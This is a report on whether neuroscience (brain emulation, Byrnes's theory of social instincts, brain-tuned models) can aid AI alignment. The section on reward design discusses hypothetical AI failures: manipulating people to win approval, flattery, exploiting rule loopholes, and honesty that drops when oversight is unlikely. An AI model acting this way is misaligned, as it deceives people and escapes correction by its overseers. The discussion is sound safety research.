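A map could also help with brain emulation, building a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works from measurements of its structure and activity. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from simulation, which produces the right behaviour without reproducing its causes. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate their style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An accurate emulation of the diarist would either recall the event or report having no memory of it.

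Emulating a person could help with alignment because the emulation would start with human values. People could emulate someone they trust and have copies help supervise AI, or gradually make the emulation more intelligent.

Besides a wiring diagram, an emulation needs data on how strongly and how quickly each neuron responds, which requires recordings from living brains. Nobody has recorded the individual signals of every neuron in any animal's brain. The best recordings in worms cover about half the neurons, and only when the worm is held still. In mice, scientists can record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording all 70 million at 200 times a second, the rate Schons uses, would produce 700 times as much data.

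The leading fly model, from 2024, includes the whole wiring diagram and gives a reasonable account of how neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding. But the modellers had to silence most of the virtual brain to get that result, and the model can't fly or learn.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal such as a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, after an investment of about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, while the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, which would rule out copying a particular trusted person.

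Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues put more weight on what is still unknown. An emulation might need details of hormones, non-neuronal cells or individual proteins, and most existing maps lack them. They recommend using worms, fish and flies to find out which details matter before anyone commits to a mammal. They also expect recordings of individual cells in larger brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to infer much of a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

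### Would an emulation come soon enough to help?

In the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), LessWrong writer djbinder accepts Schons's dates for a world without AGI, then considers how quickly AGI could finish the work. AI could make proofreading almost free, but three stages would still depend on chemistry and living cells, and they mostly have to happen in order.

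| Stage | Estimated time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Every scan destroys a brain, and a mistake means starting another |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

djbinder thinks the whole process could take about six months if nearly everything worked the first time, but that more than a year is likelier. The human scan would also need an enormous amount of equipment. Finishing it in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and finishing in three months would take four times as many.

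Learning how neurons change is the most uncertain stage. Most existing models keep the strength of each connection fixed, so an emulation built that way could not form lasting memories. To fix this, scientists would have to measure how connections change over hours and days, but the microscopes that show connections clearly work only on dead tissue. Small errors could matter a great deal, and an inaccurate emulation might be like someone who is drunk or mentally ill, since drugs and lost sleep can alter mood and learning without changing the wiring much.

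Even a good emulation would be expensive. djbinder estimates that it would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, while running at most about five times as fast as a person. Hiring the original person would cost far less. Most of the detailed costings are rough and come from appendices that Claude largely wrote, but even a tenfold error wouldn't close the gap.

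The memo's safety argument also rests on reasons other than cost. Researchers can inspect a language model's internal workings more easily than a brain's, and they will have put far more effort into training and testing the model. A person who was trustworthy in ordinary life might not remain so as software, with copies of themselves and unusual power. Researchers can also learn what people value by asking them, without mapping their brains.

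The last point is the weakest. An AI system may know exactly what people value and still not act on it, which is the central worry about alignment. An accurate emulation would act for the same reasons as the person it copies. This is supporters' best argument for having an emulation, but it doesn't mean one could be built sooner.

### What supporters can say about the dates

A long pause in AI development would change the dates, and djbinder agrees that this is the best case for investing in emulation. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that countries could agree on a pause. It also estimates that spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by only about nine days. That would matter only if the pause collapsed in those nine days, to which the memo gives a 0.3% chance. If emulations arriving in time would cut existential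 risk by ten percentage points, then the $100 million reduces it by:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.000003

That is three in a million. djbinder considers this too little to justify spending $100 million, but thinks a $10 million grant, which would do about five times as much good per dollar, might be worthwhile. This verdict depends on the guesses, and someone who raised both 10% figures to 50% would get a result 25 times as large. By the same standard, they should probably support spending the $100 million.

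Supporters can also point out that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so forecasts based on current progress are a poor guide to what a very large programme could do. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, has proposed such a programme, and *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* records a discussion of it with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the first roadmap for emulation in 2008. One of its main topics was whether the lack of a way to barcode neurons would block the plan. PRISM has since shown that barcodes can work in a small piece of mouse brain. Schons found the idea of emulation absurd in 2023 and now thinks readers may live to see a human one. But a small field can't usefully absorb a billion dollars at once, because new staff need training and new laboratories take years to build. djbinder expects extra money to have almost no useful effect if AGI is less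 than five years away.

Speeding up the field could also do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but that a programme is much more likely to solve only some of the problems. Its partial results could make AI more capable without making it safer. The memo estimates that each $100 million would speed up AI progress by only about one day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI.

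The benefits of a brain map are hard to separate from the risk that it speeds up AI capabilities. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone says that the brain's reward functions are the secret of its success. If he is right, a map of them might help alignment a great deal, but developers could also use it to build more capable systems. If AI developers have little left to learn from neuroscience, the map is safer but also less useful.

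### What could be ready by December 2029

| Project | Ready by December 2029? |
|---|---|
| More fly and fish connectomes | Almost certainly |
| Wiring and activity from the same fish | Very likely |
| An accurate fly or fish emulation | Possibly, at the early end of Schons's range |
| A mouse brain region of 10 to 20 cubic millimetres | Probably, if teams keep to current plans |
| Images of a whole mouse brain | Only with large funding very soon |
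| A complete, proofread mouse connectome | Unlikely unless AI takes over proofreading |
| A mouse or human emulation | No |

The fish project is nearly finished. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then imaged the same brain to map its wiring (the connectome), which they expected to finish in 2026. With activity and wiring data from the same fish, modellers can test how much of a brain's activity they can predict from its wiring. If they can predict little in a fish, there is little reason to expect a mouse connectome alone to explain reward signals.

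For alignment, the choice of which part of the mouse brain to map matters as much as the size of that part. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme that aims to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. One of its largest projects covers the hippocampus. A block of similar size could hold the hypothalamus, a small region near the base of the brain that helps to control hunger, fear, sex and parenting. This region is much closer to what Marblestone and Payne want to study. The block would cut through the long fibres that link the hypothalamus to the rest of the brain, so researchers would need other methods to find out where those fibres lead. A team could still try to map the hypothalamus by 2029, without waiting for a map of the whole brain.

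Tracing and proofreading are well suited to handing over to AI, because AI already does much of the work and people can check samples of it. Preparing and imaging the tissue is harder to hand over. The zebrafish team needed hundreds of attempts to get its data, and an AI system would still have to wait for each new piece of tissue to swell, take up the stain and be imaged. If people have a reliable method for a ten-cubic-millimetre block by 2029, AI systems could start scaling it up straight away instead of repeating those failures.

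## Could brain research show how human social motives are built?

A wiring map of the hypothalamus would show which neurons connect, but not which of them make an animal care about its companions. To find those neurons, researchers need some idea of what the circuit should look like. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has spent years developing a theory of how people come to care about one another. He hopes it will help engineers build something similar into AI. Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the plan to map five mammal brains, thinks the theory deserves a large experimental programme.

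### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, can do little useful at birth and learns from experience, much as an AI model does in training. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It runs reflexes and produces rewards and punishments, which shape the motives the learning subsystem develops. An AI engineer would call the source of these rewards and punishments a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training.

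Marblestone explains in an essay for Asterisk that evolution couldn't train animals by rewarding survival or reproduction directly, because the reward would come too late to learn from. Instead, animals find intermediate things rewarding, such as food, warmth, play and company. Squirrels and people have much the same learning machinery, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because the mix of rewards differs between species.

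The steering subsystem has crude detectors, for example for faces or scuttling movements, but no concept of a colleague. Yet a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague they admire feels ashamed. The idea of an admired colleague exists only as a learned pattern in the cortex, and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will hold it. Explaining how innate reactions get attached to learned ideas is a version of what cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem.

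Byrnes's solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) is a large set of small learning circuits, which he calls thought assessors or short-term predictors. Each receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem. Suppose a spider runs across the floor. The brainstem detects the movement, raises the heart rate and pulls attention to the spider. An assessor compares its prediction of that reaction with what happened, then strengthens the inputs that would have improved the prediction. After a few such encounters, any thought about spiders can trigger the assessor. If somebody then mentions a spider behind you, the assessor predicts alarm and the brainstem acts on the prediction, although it has detected nothing and has no concept of a spider.

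Without the shift of attention, someone who had been daydreaming about a singer would learn to feel alarmed by the singer. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, mostly in the striatum and nearby areas such as the amygdala. One would predict how good or bad a thought is overall, and others would predict specific reactions such as crying or goosebumps.

### From tickling to jokes

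Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. *A Theory of Laughter* starts from the idea that laughter evolved as a play signal, which stops a mock fight from turning into a real one. Byrnes proposes a simple innate rule. If the steering subsystem has some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and evidence of company, it produces laughter and makes the person feel livelier and less worried.

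A tickled baby meets all three conditions without having to understand anything. The touch is a little like an attack, while the parent's face and voice signal company and safety. Each laugh trains an assessor, which learns what the cortex was representing just before. Soon the baby laughs when the parent's hands start to move. Over the years, the danger can become as abstract as an awkward remark or a moment of confusion in a joke. The laughter also teaches the learning subsystem to treat the people and situations involved as safe and friendly.

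Some medical evidence links laughter to the hypothalamus. BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter* reports that people who have seizures of laughter often have damage there, though others have it at the front of the frontal or temporal lobes. Marblestone also cites experiments on tickled rats. In the best known, researchers found neurons in the periaqueductal grey, part of the midbrain, that were active during both tickling and play, and the rats played less when researchers blocked that area.

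These findings also fit a more conventional account, such as the one in a Gresham College lecture, in which the cortex recognises that something is funny and the brainstem coordinates the laugh. Byrnes's theory also predicts a genetically specified group of neurons that combines the evidence of danger and safety. Nobody has yet shown that such a group works as he describes.

### How someone else's pain could become a reward signal

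Compassion requires the steering subsystem to have information about another person's feelings. Suppose I see Zoe, who looks upset. In Byrnes's account, innate detectors for faces and voices switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person". For a fraction of a second, the signal turns my attention away from my own bodily sensations. My cortex is now modelling Zoe, so any feeling it represents is probably hers. An assessor that learned from my own experience to recognise displeasure responds to that representation. Because the person signal is on, the steering subsystem attributes the displeasure to Zoe rather than to me.

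Byrnes draws the next step as a circuit, but its simplest form is a product:

reward = *a* × *f* × *p*

Here *p* is how pleased the other person seems, and is negative if they are suffering. The friendship term *f* is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and *a* is how much the encounter matters to me. A friend's suffering gives a negative reward (compassion), and an enemy's suffering gives a positive one (spite), because two negatives multiply to a positive. I may feel equally friendly towards my boss and my neighbour but react more strongly to my boss's mood, because *a* is larger for my boss.

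The same circuit could also make people want to be liked. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone looking at me is usually thinking about me, so I would often get the reward when someone is pleased with me in particular.

Byrnes regards the two subsystems and the assessors as very well established, and is fairly confident about his account of how we read other people's feelings. He calls the specific social circuits speculative, and oversimplified at best. Rats, for example, will free a trapped companion if they feel friendly towards it, as the compassion circuit predicts. But Byrnes points out that they may do this simply because they find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

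### What a reward designer would get

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), published in July, describes Byrnes's four months of applying the theory to AI. He would start with Sympathy Reward, which makes the AI want people to feel good, and Approval Reward, which makes it want them to think well of it. A developer could remove most of the spite by keeping *f* always positive, although an AI that never felt anger might be worse at recognising it in people.

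Neither reward is safe alone. A powerful system with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward pushes against this because, in people, it leads to pride and respect for social norms. But it can also lead to flattery, and a capable enough system could get approval by manipulating people's minds. Byrnes thinks there should be a workable balance between the two but doesn't know where it is.

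To build these rewards, engineers would need to locate the AI's concepts of human emotions, perhaps by showing it a lot of video and then searching inside the model. They would also need to ensure it used those concepts whenever it dealt with people. For Approval Reward, the AI would also have to talk to real people, and the developers could choose whose opinion counted.

An AI might extend its sympathy too narrowly and ignore people, or too widely and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its good behaviour might also depend on the balance of power between it and people. Byrnes's main worry in *My AGI safety research* (2025) was that social instincts work well only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of similar power. By July 2026 he thought that some motives could survive a large imbalance of power. He says his own honesty comes less from fear of being caught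 than from pride, which grew out of a strong dislike of being confused. He would now try to build an AI with that temperament. It would work out what people should do about advanced AI and tell them, even if they disliked the answer. He expects the plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse.

Developers also face a dilemma about when to stop using human judgements to train what the AI wants. If they continue, the AI will eventually meet situations in which those judgements no longer reflect what people meant. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did.

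A developer finalizing the design of an automated AI researcher in 2027 therefore couldn't take a finished reward function from this work. The list of failures may be more useful at that stage, because engineers could turn some of it into tests for current models. For instance, they could check whether a model becomes less honest as its chance of being caught falls towards zero.

### What the animal evidence supports

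Marblestone's first piece of evidence is a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues. They sorted cells into types by measuring which genes were active in each, then mapped where the types were. A disproportionate number of types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone argues that a general-purpose learner can be fairly uniform, while an innate teacher needs many specialised parts. The pattern fits that argument, but these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which might need many types of cell even if none helped train the cortex. Gene activity also doesn't show what a cell's signals do. The atlas therefore supports a broad division between innate and learned circuits, but provides almost no evidence about thought assessors.

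The study of loneliness from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard comes much closer to a social motive. The researchers kept mice alone, then reunited them with others and watched how much extra contact they sought. One group of hypothalamic neurons was active during isolation and another at reunion. The researchers linked the first to the need for company and the second to its satisfaction, which required touch. This is good evidence that innate circuits can create a social drive that works somewhat like hunger. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different hypothalamic circuit, which combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating.

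Wanting company is different from caring how companions feel, and neither study shows a mouse responding to another's welfare. Byrnes sees little use for loneliness in alignment. But the neurons that Dulac's team found are in the preoptic area, where Byrnes guesses the "thinking of a person" signal might be, so it would be reasonable to start looking for that signal there.

The songbird work is the best evidence that rewards can depend on something learned. A young zebra finch memorises an older male's song and then practises thousands of times. Jesse Goldberg's laboratory at Cornell recorded dopamine neurons in singing finches while sometimes playing a distorting sound over one syllable. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when the bird might have expected distortion but the syllable came through clean. The birds got no food for singing well, so the signal must have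 come from a comparison inside the brain. The error signals became much weaker when a male sang to a female. An innate system therefore seems able to use a learned standard and to change how much that standard matters when the bird has company. But the experiments didn't show how the bird's brain acquired its evaluator, and a thought assessor trained by innate reactions is only one possibility.

Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning. That fits a brain with many teaching signals better than one with a single reward, though it reveals little about compassion. Marblestone also cites a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. It starts with a simple detector for one object moving another, uses this to learn what hands look like, and then uses hands to learn where people are looking.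 The model shows that a crude innate signal could teach a social concept, but it doesn't show that infants learn this way.

The evidence is fairly strong for innate social drives and for several separate teaching signals. It is much weaker for the process by which an animal represents another's feelings and then cares about them, which is the process alignment researchers most need to understand.

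### What theorists and laboratories could finish by 2029

Byrnes made much faster progress on the neuroscience than on the alignment research. He compares 2024, when he worked out his account of social instincts, to "zipping down a street", and 2025 to wading through mud. In neuroscience, he could use a great deal of published evidence, and he knew that his questions had answers. He had neither advantage when studying brain-like AI, which nobody has built.

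Another fast project is Byrnes's plan to compare his theory with the large literature on personality, which assumes that people differ partly because their innate drives differ in strength. One or two people could make progress in months with published data, but they would need to write down their predictions first. If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish to be liked, we might expect the two to vary together. Byrnes thinks they don't, and his explanation is that different situations set off the circuit in different people. That could be true, but it could fit almost any result.

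Theorists could also use existing brain atlases to choose targets for experiments. To find the "thinking of a person" signal, Byrnes suggests locating an innate detector, such as the one for faces, then following its connections and testing each destination. Published tracing data could shorten the list of destinations, but the tests need living animals. Researchers would have to record a mouse's neurons when it meets another mouse and when it only has reason to expect one, then switch those neurons off to see what changes. Preparing the animals, recording from them and repeating the result could easily take two or three years for a single destination.

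The laughter theory may be a better theory to test first, because researchers already know how to tickle rats and where in the brain to look. They could vary threat and safety separately and search for neurons that respond only to the right combination. A laboratory that already does such recordings might have an answer by 2029. A positive result would support only the innate half of the theory, and showing that an assessor learns from those neurons would take another round of experiments.

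Marblestone thinks that testing the whole theory without a better brain map would mean searching without much idea of where to look. He wants brain-mapping megaprojects and new research groups, which he expects to take "more than a few years" to produce results. Byrnes would like a complete account of human emotions, and thinks it might require a complete human connectome and a huge amount of interpretation. Neither those results nor that account will be ready by December 2029 unless AI speeds up laboratory work.

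### If transformative AI grows out of language models

Marblestone accepts that if large language models can reach general intelligence with roughly their present design, Byrnes's theory would contribute little to AI safety. This is the most serious objection to working on the theory now, because the forecasts of automated AI research in 2027 are largely extrapolations from language models.

Byrnes replies in *My AGI safety research* that nobody knows what kind of algorithm will produce AGI, and that far fewer people are preparing for a brain-like one. He also expects language models to stop improving before they become a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself. In December 2025 he admitted that they hadn't stopped improving yet, and they still haven't. METR's assessment suggests that progress has sped up.

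Byrnes wrote in July 2026, in a discussion of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), that humans can do a kind of "figuring things out" over long periods that language models will never manage. He said this was an opinion he wasn't defending and that he found it hard to turn into concrete predictions. He argued that mathematicians could quickly understand the models' recent results using ideas they already had. By contrast, AlphaZero, an earlier game-playing AI, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go within days. Language models have proved much harder theorems since July. Byrnes could still be right that they will never build a whole new science, but they may not need to do that to automate AI research. The hedging argument is therefore the better of his two replies for a three-year plan.

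The theory could still matter for language models if developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Byrnes thinks today's models get most of their abilities, and much of their decency, from imitating human text. In his invented example, imitation raises the chance of solving a problem from practically zero to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from 0.1% to 90%. Measured by how much each narrows the possible answers, imitation contributes 322 bits and reinforcement learning only 10. He expects more reinforcement learning to dilute the decency. One reader objected that a model's goals might take very little information to specify, so a small amount of reinforcement learning could change them greatly. Byrnes called that a very reasonable position. On either view, reward design matters more as developers use more reinforcement learning.

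Developers may also add new parts to language models. *My research agenda and work* argues that systems for continuous learning and planning are the most likely additions on the way to AI capable of taking control. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes's 2025 case for a brain-like route, had worked on models of deeper brain structures and also expected "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". An artificial steering subsystem could be one of these additions. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* explores treating the language model as the learning subsystem, but warns that the details are difficult. Unlike a person's assessors, which learn from the reactions of one body, a language model learns to imitate many different characters.

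Automated AI researchers might also invent the brain-like design themselves. Byrnes imagines its inventors finding an empty slot in their code labelled "reward function" and searching the literature for something to put there. If the inventors are AI systems, a clear account of what has been tried and why it fails would help them. Someone would need to write it beforehand, because Byrnes expects other groups to build their own versions within a year or two of the first, possibly within months.

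Some alignment researchers doubt that an AI needs human-like motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives only have to make it behave safely in situations it actually meets and where it could do serious harm. If that is right, developers could focus on training and testing for those situations without finding out how compassion works. The essay acknowledges that this leaves some worries unanswered, including an AI that pursues a long-term goal through loopholes in its own rules.

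### Could the research make AI more capable?

Neuroscience has helped make AI more capable in the past. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system reused past experience in a way that resembles replay in the hippocampus, and it learned from errors in predicted reward, as some dopamine neurons appear to do. Later language models were based much less on the brain, so the past contribution isn't enough to determine how large the risk is now.

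Byrnes thinks the dangerous knowledge is the cortex's learning algorithm. Once someone understands it, he expects even simple rewards to produce impressive and profitable systems, while nobody will know which rewards would make a system kind. That is a reason to study the hypothalamus and brainstem (the steering subsystem) first and leave the cortex alone. But Marblestone thinks training signals are the ingredient of AI that developers have explored least. If so, they would look to the steering subsystem for their next advance.

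A funder who can't settle that disagreement could still choose which steering circuits to support research on. Rewards for curiosity, exploration and play help animals acquire skills, so they seem most likely to help a developer build a more capable system. Circuits for compassion or approval are less obviously useful for building capable systems and more useful for alignment. The distinction isn't perfect, because Byrnes wants to get honesty from a drive to resolve confusion, which sounds like curiosity. He replies that any capable agent will want to avoid confusion anyway, so the drive adds little to its abilities.

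The choice of experiment also matters, because a whole-brain map would reveal the cortex along with everything else, whereas a study of the preoptic area would mostly reveal social and bodily drives. Withholding a dangerous result might be difficult. Byrnes says most groups trying to build brain-like AI, including colleagues at Astera, are committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly. He also asks readers not to start a brain-like AI company in the hope of being more careful than the others. OpenAI began with a similar hope, and he thinks the competing projects that followed made the situation worse.

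## Can existing brain recordings and methods improve AI systems now?

Testing Byrnes's theory would take experiments that nobody has run. But neuroscientists already have many brain recordings, and methods developed over decades for working out what complex networks do. AI engineers could try using either within a single development cycle, because most of the slow work of collecting the recordings and developing the methods is done.

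The fullest survey of the possibilities is a roadmap of about 100 pages. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, group the proposals by what they might improve. Robustness means coping safely with unusual inputs. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean rather than what they literally say, and assurance means checking that it works as intended. Some proposals aim instead to simulate a mind along with whatever makes it safe. The roadmap's verdicts are in words, with no scores:

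| Proposal | Aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model an animal's senses and copy what makes them reliable | Robustness | Feasible in mice and macaques now, speculative in humans |
| Simulate a whole animal from its recorded activity and behaviour | Simulation | Progress likely, but the value for safety is hard to judge |
| Simulate a brain neuron by neuron | Simulation | Perhaps the most direct route to human-like AI, but much of the data is missing |
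| Build AI from explicit models of human reasoning | Simulation, assurance | Within reach of today's technology |
| Fine-tune AI on brain recordings | Specification, robustness | Promising, but with no clear demonstration relevant to safety |
| Train AI on tasks in the order evolution posed them | Specification | Large potential benefits, but needs new algorithms and environments |
| Infer the rewards that brains learn from | Specification | Promising but difficult, with little relevant data |
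| Use neuroscience methods to look inside AI models | Assurance | Useful, though AI researchers may have absorbed many of the insights already |

The roadmap accepts the criticism that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to influence AI. It estimates that the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. AI computing doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over three years, electrode recording would grow about 1.5 times, imaging nearly 4 times and AI computing 12 to 64 times. One of the roadmap's writers also admits, in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, that scientists know little about many of the mental abilities that matter most for safety, such as how people simulate other minds in order to cooperate.

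For a three-year plan, the most useful proposals are therefore those that can start from existing material: training on brain recordings, and borrowing methods.

### How to train a network on a brain

*Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes the procedure for speech. Volunteers listen to recordings inside a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Researchers discard the noisiest voxels, then play the same audio to an existing speech model. They average the model's output over a stretch of audio and add a new layer that turns the average into a predicted response for each voxel. Training reduces the total squared error:

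error = Σ (predicted response − measured response)²

To reduce it, the researchers adjust both the new layer and most of the speech model. If they adjusted only the new layer, they would learn how well the model already matches the brain but wouldn't change the model. They train a separate model for each participant because the number of usable voxels differs between people.

Vision researchers usually keep the network's original task and add a penalty:

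total error = task error + λ × mismatch with the brain

Here λ sets how much the brain data count. The mismatch can be measured by comparing which inputs the brain and the network each represent as similar. For example, if a mouse's neurons respond almost identically to two photographs, the network gets a penalty for representing them very differently. This comparison doesn't require matching individual artificial neurons to real ones.

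A label shows only that someone judged an action to be wrong, while a recording of their brain activity may also contain traces of how they reached that judgement. A model that learned something about that process might be less likely to rely on a shortcut that works in training but fails elsewhere.

### Robustness to altered images

Researchers first tested this idea on images. A change too small for people to notice can make an image recognition system confidently label a chihuahua as a microwave. Monkeys and people are much harder to fool, so several teams tried to transfer some of that robustness from brains to networks. Mineault and colleagues summarise four of the studies, with gains that appear to be in percentage points:

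| Recordings | Use | Alteration | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mouse neurons, 5,100 images | Matching patterns of similarity | Random noise | 12.9–22.5 |
| 188 macaque neurons, 2,880 images | Matching the network's activity to the brain's | Deliberate attacks | 9.6–20.9 |
| 102 macaque neurons, 450 textures and noise samples | Designing a first stage that resembles the visual cortex | Strong deliberate attacks | 18.1–37.1 |
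| 458 macaque neurons, 24,075 images | Predicting the neurons' responses as a second task | Common distortions | 9.0 |

These gains look large, but Mineault and colleagues point out that most of the studies they surveyed compared the new networks only with unprotected ones. The usual protection is adversarial training, in which engineers alter images to fool the network and then train it on those images.

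To make a fairer comparison, Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which a small, attack-resistant network stood in for the brain. They trained other networks to copy its answers, and trained some to match its internal activity too. With the smallest training set, accuracy under attack was 45% for ordinary training, 62% for matching internal activity and 68% for adversarial training. Adding activity matching to adversarial training raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Engineers could get the same gain by roughly doubling the amount of computation.

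Even this comparison gave the brain data an advantage, because the stand-in brain could supply unlimited noise-free recordings. In a second simulation with small photographs, adding noise to the recordings reduced the benefit and eventually removed it. Real recordings are always noisy. A good model of the visual cortex could filter out some of the noise, and such models need less new data if laboratories share their recordings. After training on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice, one model needed only 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

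Mineault and colleagues conclude that neural data offers only a narrow direct path to more robust AI. They still hope that understanding how brains achieve robustness will inspire better algorithms, but that would take longer.

### Speech and moral judgement

The roadmap describes more encouraging results from Moussa and colleagues, who tuned three families of speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories. The models became better at recognising speech and identifying types of sentence, which suggests that they learned something about meaning from the scans. But a model that is more capable in these ways isn't necessarily safer.

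Later studies have concentrated on how well the tuned models predict brain activity. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) uses "alignment" to mean a match between a model's activity and a brain's. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) uses two kinds of recording. fMRI follows changes in the brain over seconds, while ECoG follows them over milliseconds with electrodes on the brain's surface. Tuning on fMRI improved predictions of ECoG, so the models had probably learned about the brain's response to language and not just the quirks of a scanner. That is useful to neuroscientists, but it isn't evidence of whether a model is honest or follows a rule.

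The experiment closest to alignment used moral judgements. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four language models on existing brain scans, on a standard set of moral questions called ETHICS, or on both. The people scanned had read short scenarios and rated the morality of each action on a four-point scale. The table shows average accuracy on one part of ETHICS.

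| Model | ETHICS only | ETHICS and brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

The scans did not consistently improve results over the ordinary questions alone. Results also varied widely between training runs. For RoBERTa-large with questions alone, the 95% interval ran from about 50% to 92%, so a difference of one or two points is not meaningful.

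The models didn't become more like brains either. Karpov and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity. For DeBERTa, it rose from 0.271 before fine-tuning to 0.273 after training on both datasets, and for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large it fell slightly. The models also predicted activity in the regions of interest no better than activity in visual areas, which the researchers included as a control.

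This doesn't rule out the approach. The largest model tested had 864 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and both Karpov's team and the roadmap suggest that there may have been too little brain data. But even a clear success would have shown only that scans help a model answer moral questions, not that they make it act on the answers.

### Is it easier just to ask people?

Brain data are also harder to justify when there is cheaper evidence about how people think, such as judgements and clicks collected through a website. In some studies, people judged which images were most alike, and models tuned on those judgements coped better with unfamiliar images. In others, people clicked on the parts of a picture that helped them recognise it, and models trained on the clicks resisted some attacks better.

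Mineault and colleagues compare behaviour and brain recordings by how much information each conveys. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, and many other kinds of behaviour carry at most about 10. The best fMRI result in their survey is about 7 bits a second, and the best from implanted electrodes is about 13. An fMRI scanner also needs a dedicated room, technicians and coolant, so it is unlikely to be the cheapest option.

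The better argument for scanning is that it might reveal what people hide or can't describe, such as their motives. If researchers could tell from a scan whether somebody believed an answer or was giving it to please the listener, developers might be able to train a model on only the sincere answers. But neuroscientists haven't identified a signal for sincerity that works reliably across people and situations.

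### What a new dataset costs in time

Stanford University began a project in November 2026 that could remedy the shortage of data. The team plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the recordings (Mesa, 2026, *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain*). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount.

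That is about 140 hours per person. For comparison, a French-led project that began in 2014 has scanned 11 people, many for close to 40 hours each, according to EBRAINS's *Individual Brain Charting*. That is a total of at most about 440 hours, so Stanford is aiming for more than 30 times as much scanning in less than half the time.

*University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) explains that the team needs two kinds of recording. A powerful fMRI scanner shows where brain activity occurs but not exactly when. A wearable helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields times activity to the millisecond but locates it less precisely. On 11 November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants. If it starts in January 2027 and records at a steady rate, it will have about 8,400 hours of recordings by the end of 2029.

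The five-year schedule could be much shorter. A participant scanned for two hours a week would finish 140 hours in about 16 months. Scanning all 100 people at that pace would take 200 hours of recording a week, compared with about 54 under the current plan. With enough scanners and staff, the team could therefore collect everything before December 2029.

Collecting brain recordings quickly is less useful if they don't cover the right topics. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten campaigns, each covering a new area of mental life. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, then answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The project's stated aims are better neuroscience and medical care. Alignment researchers might gain more by persuading the team to include honesty or moral choice in an early campaign than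 by collecting their own data. The institute promises to share its data and models freely, but to help within three years, it would have to release each campaign's data as soon as they are ready.

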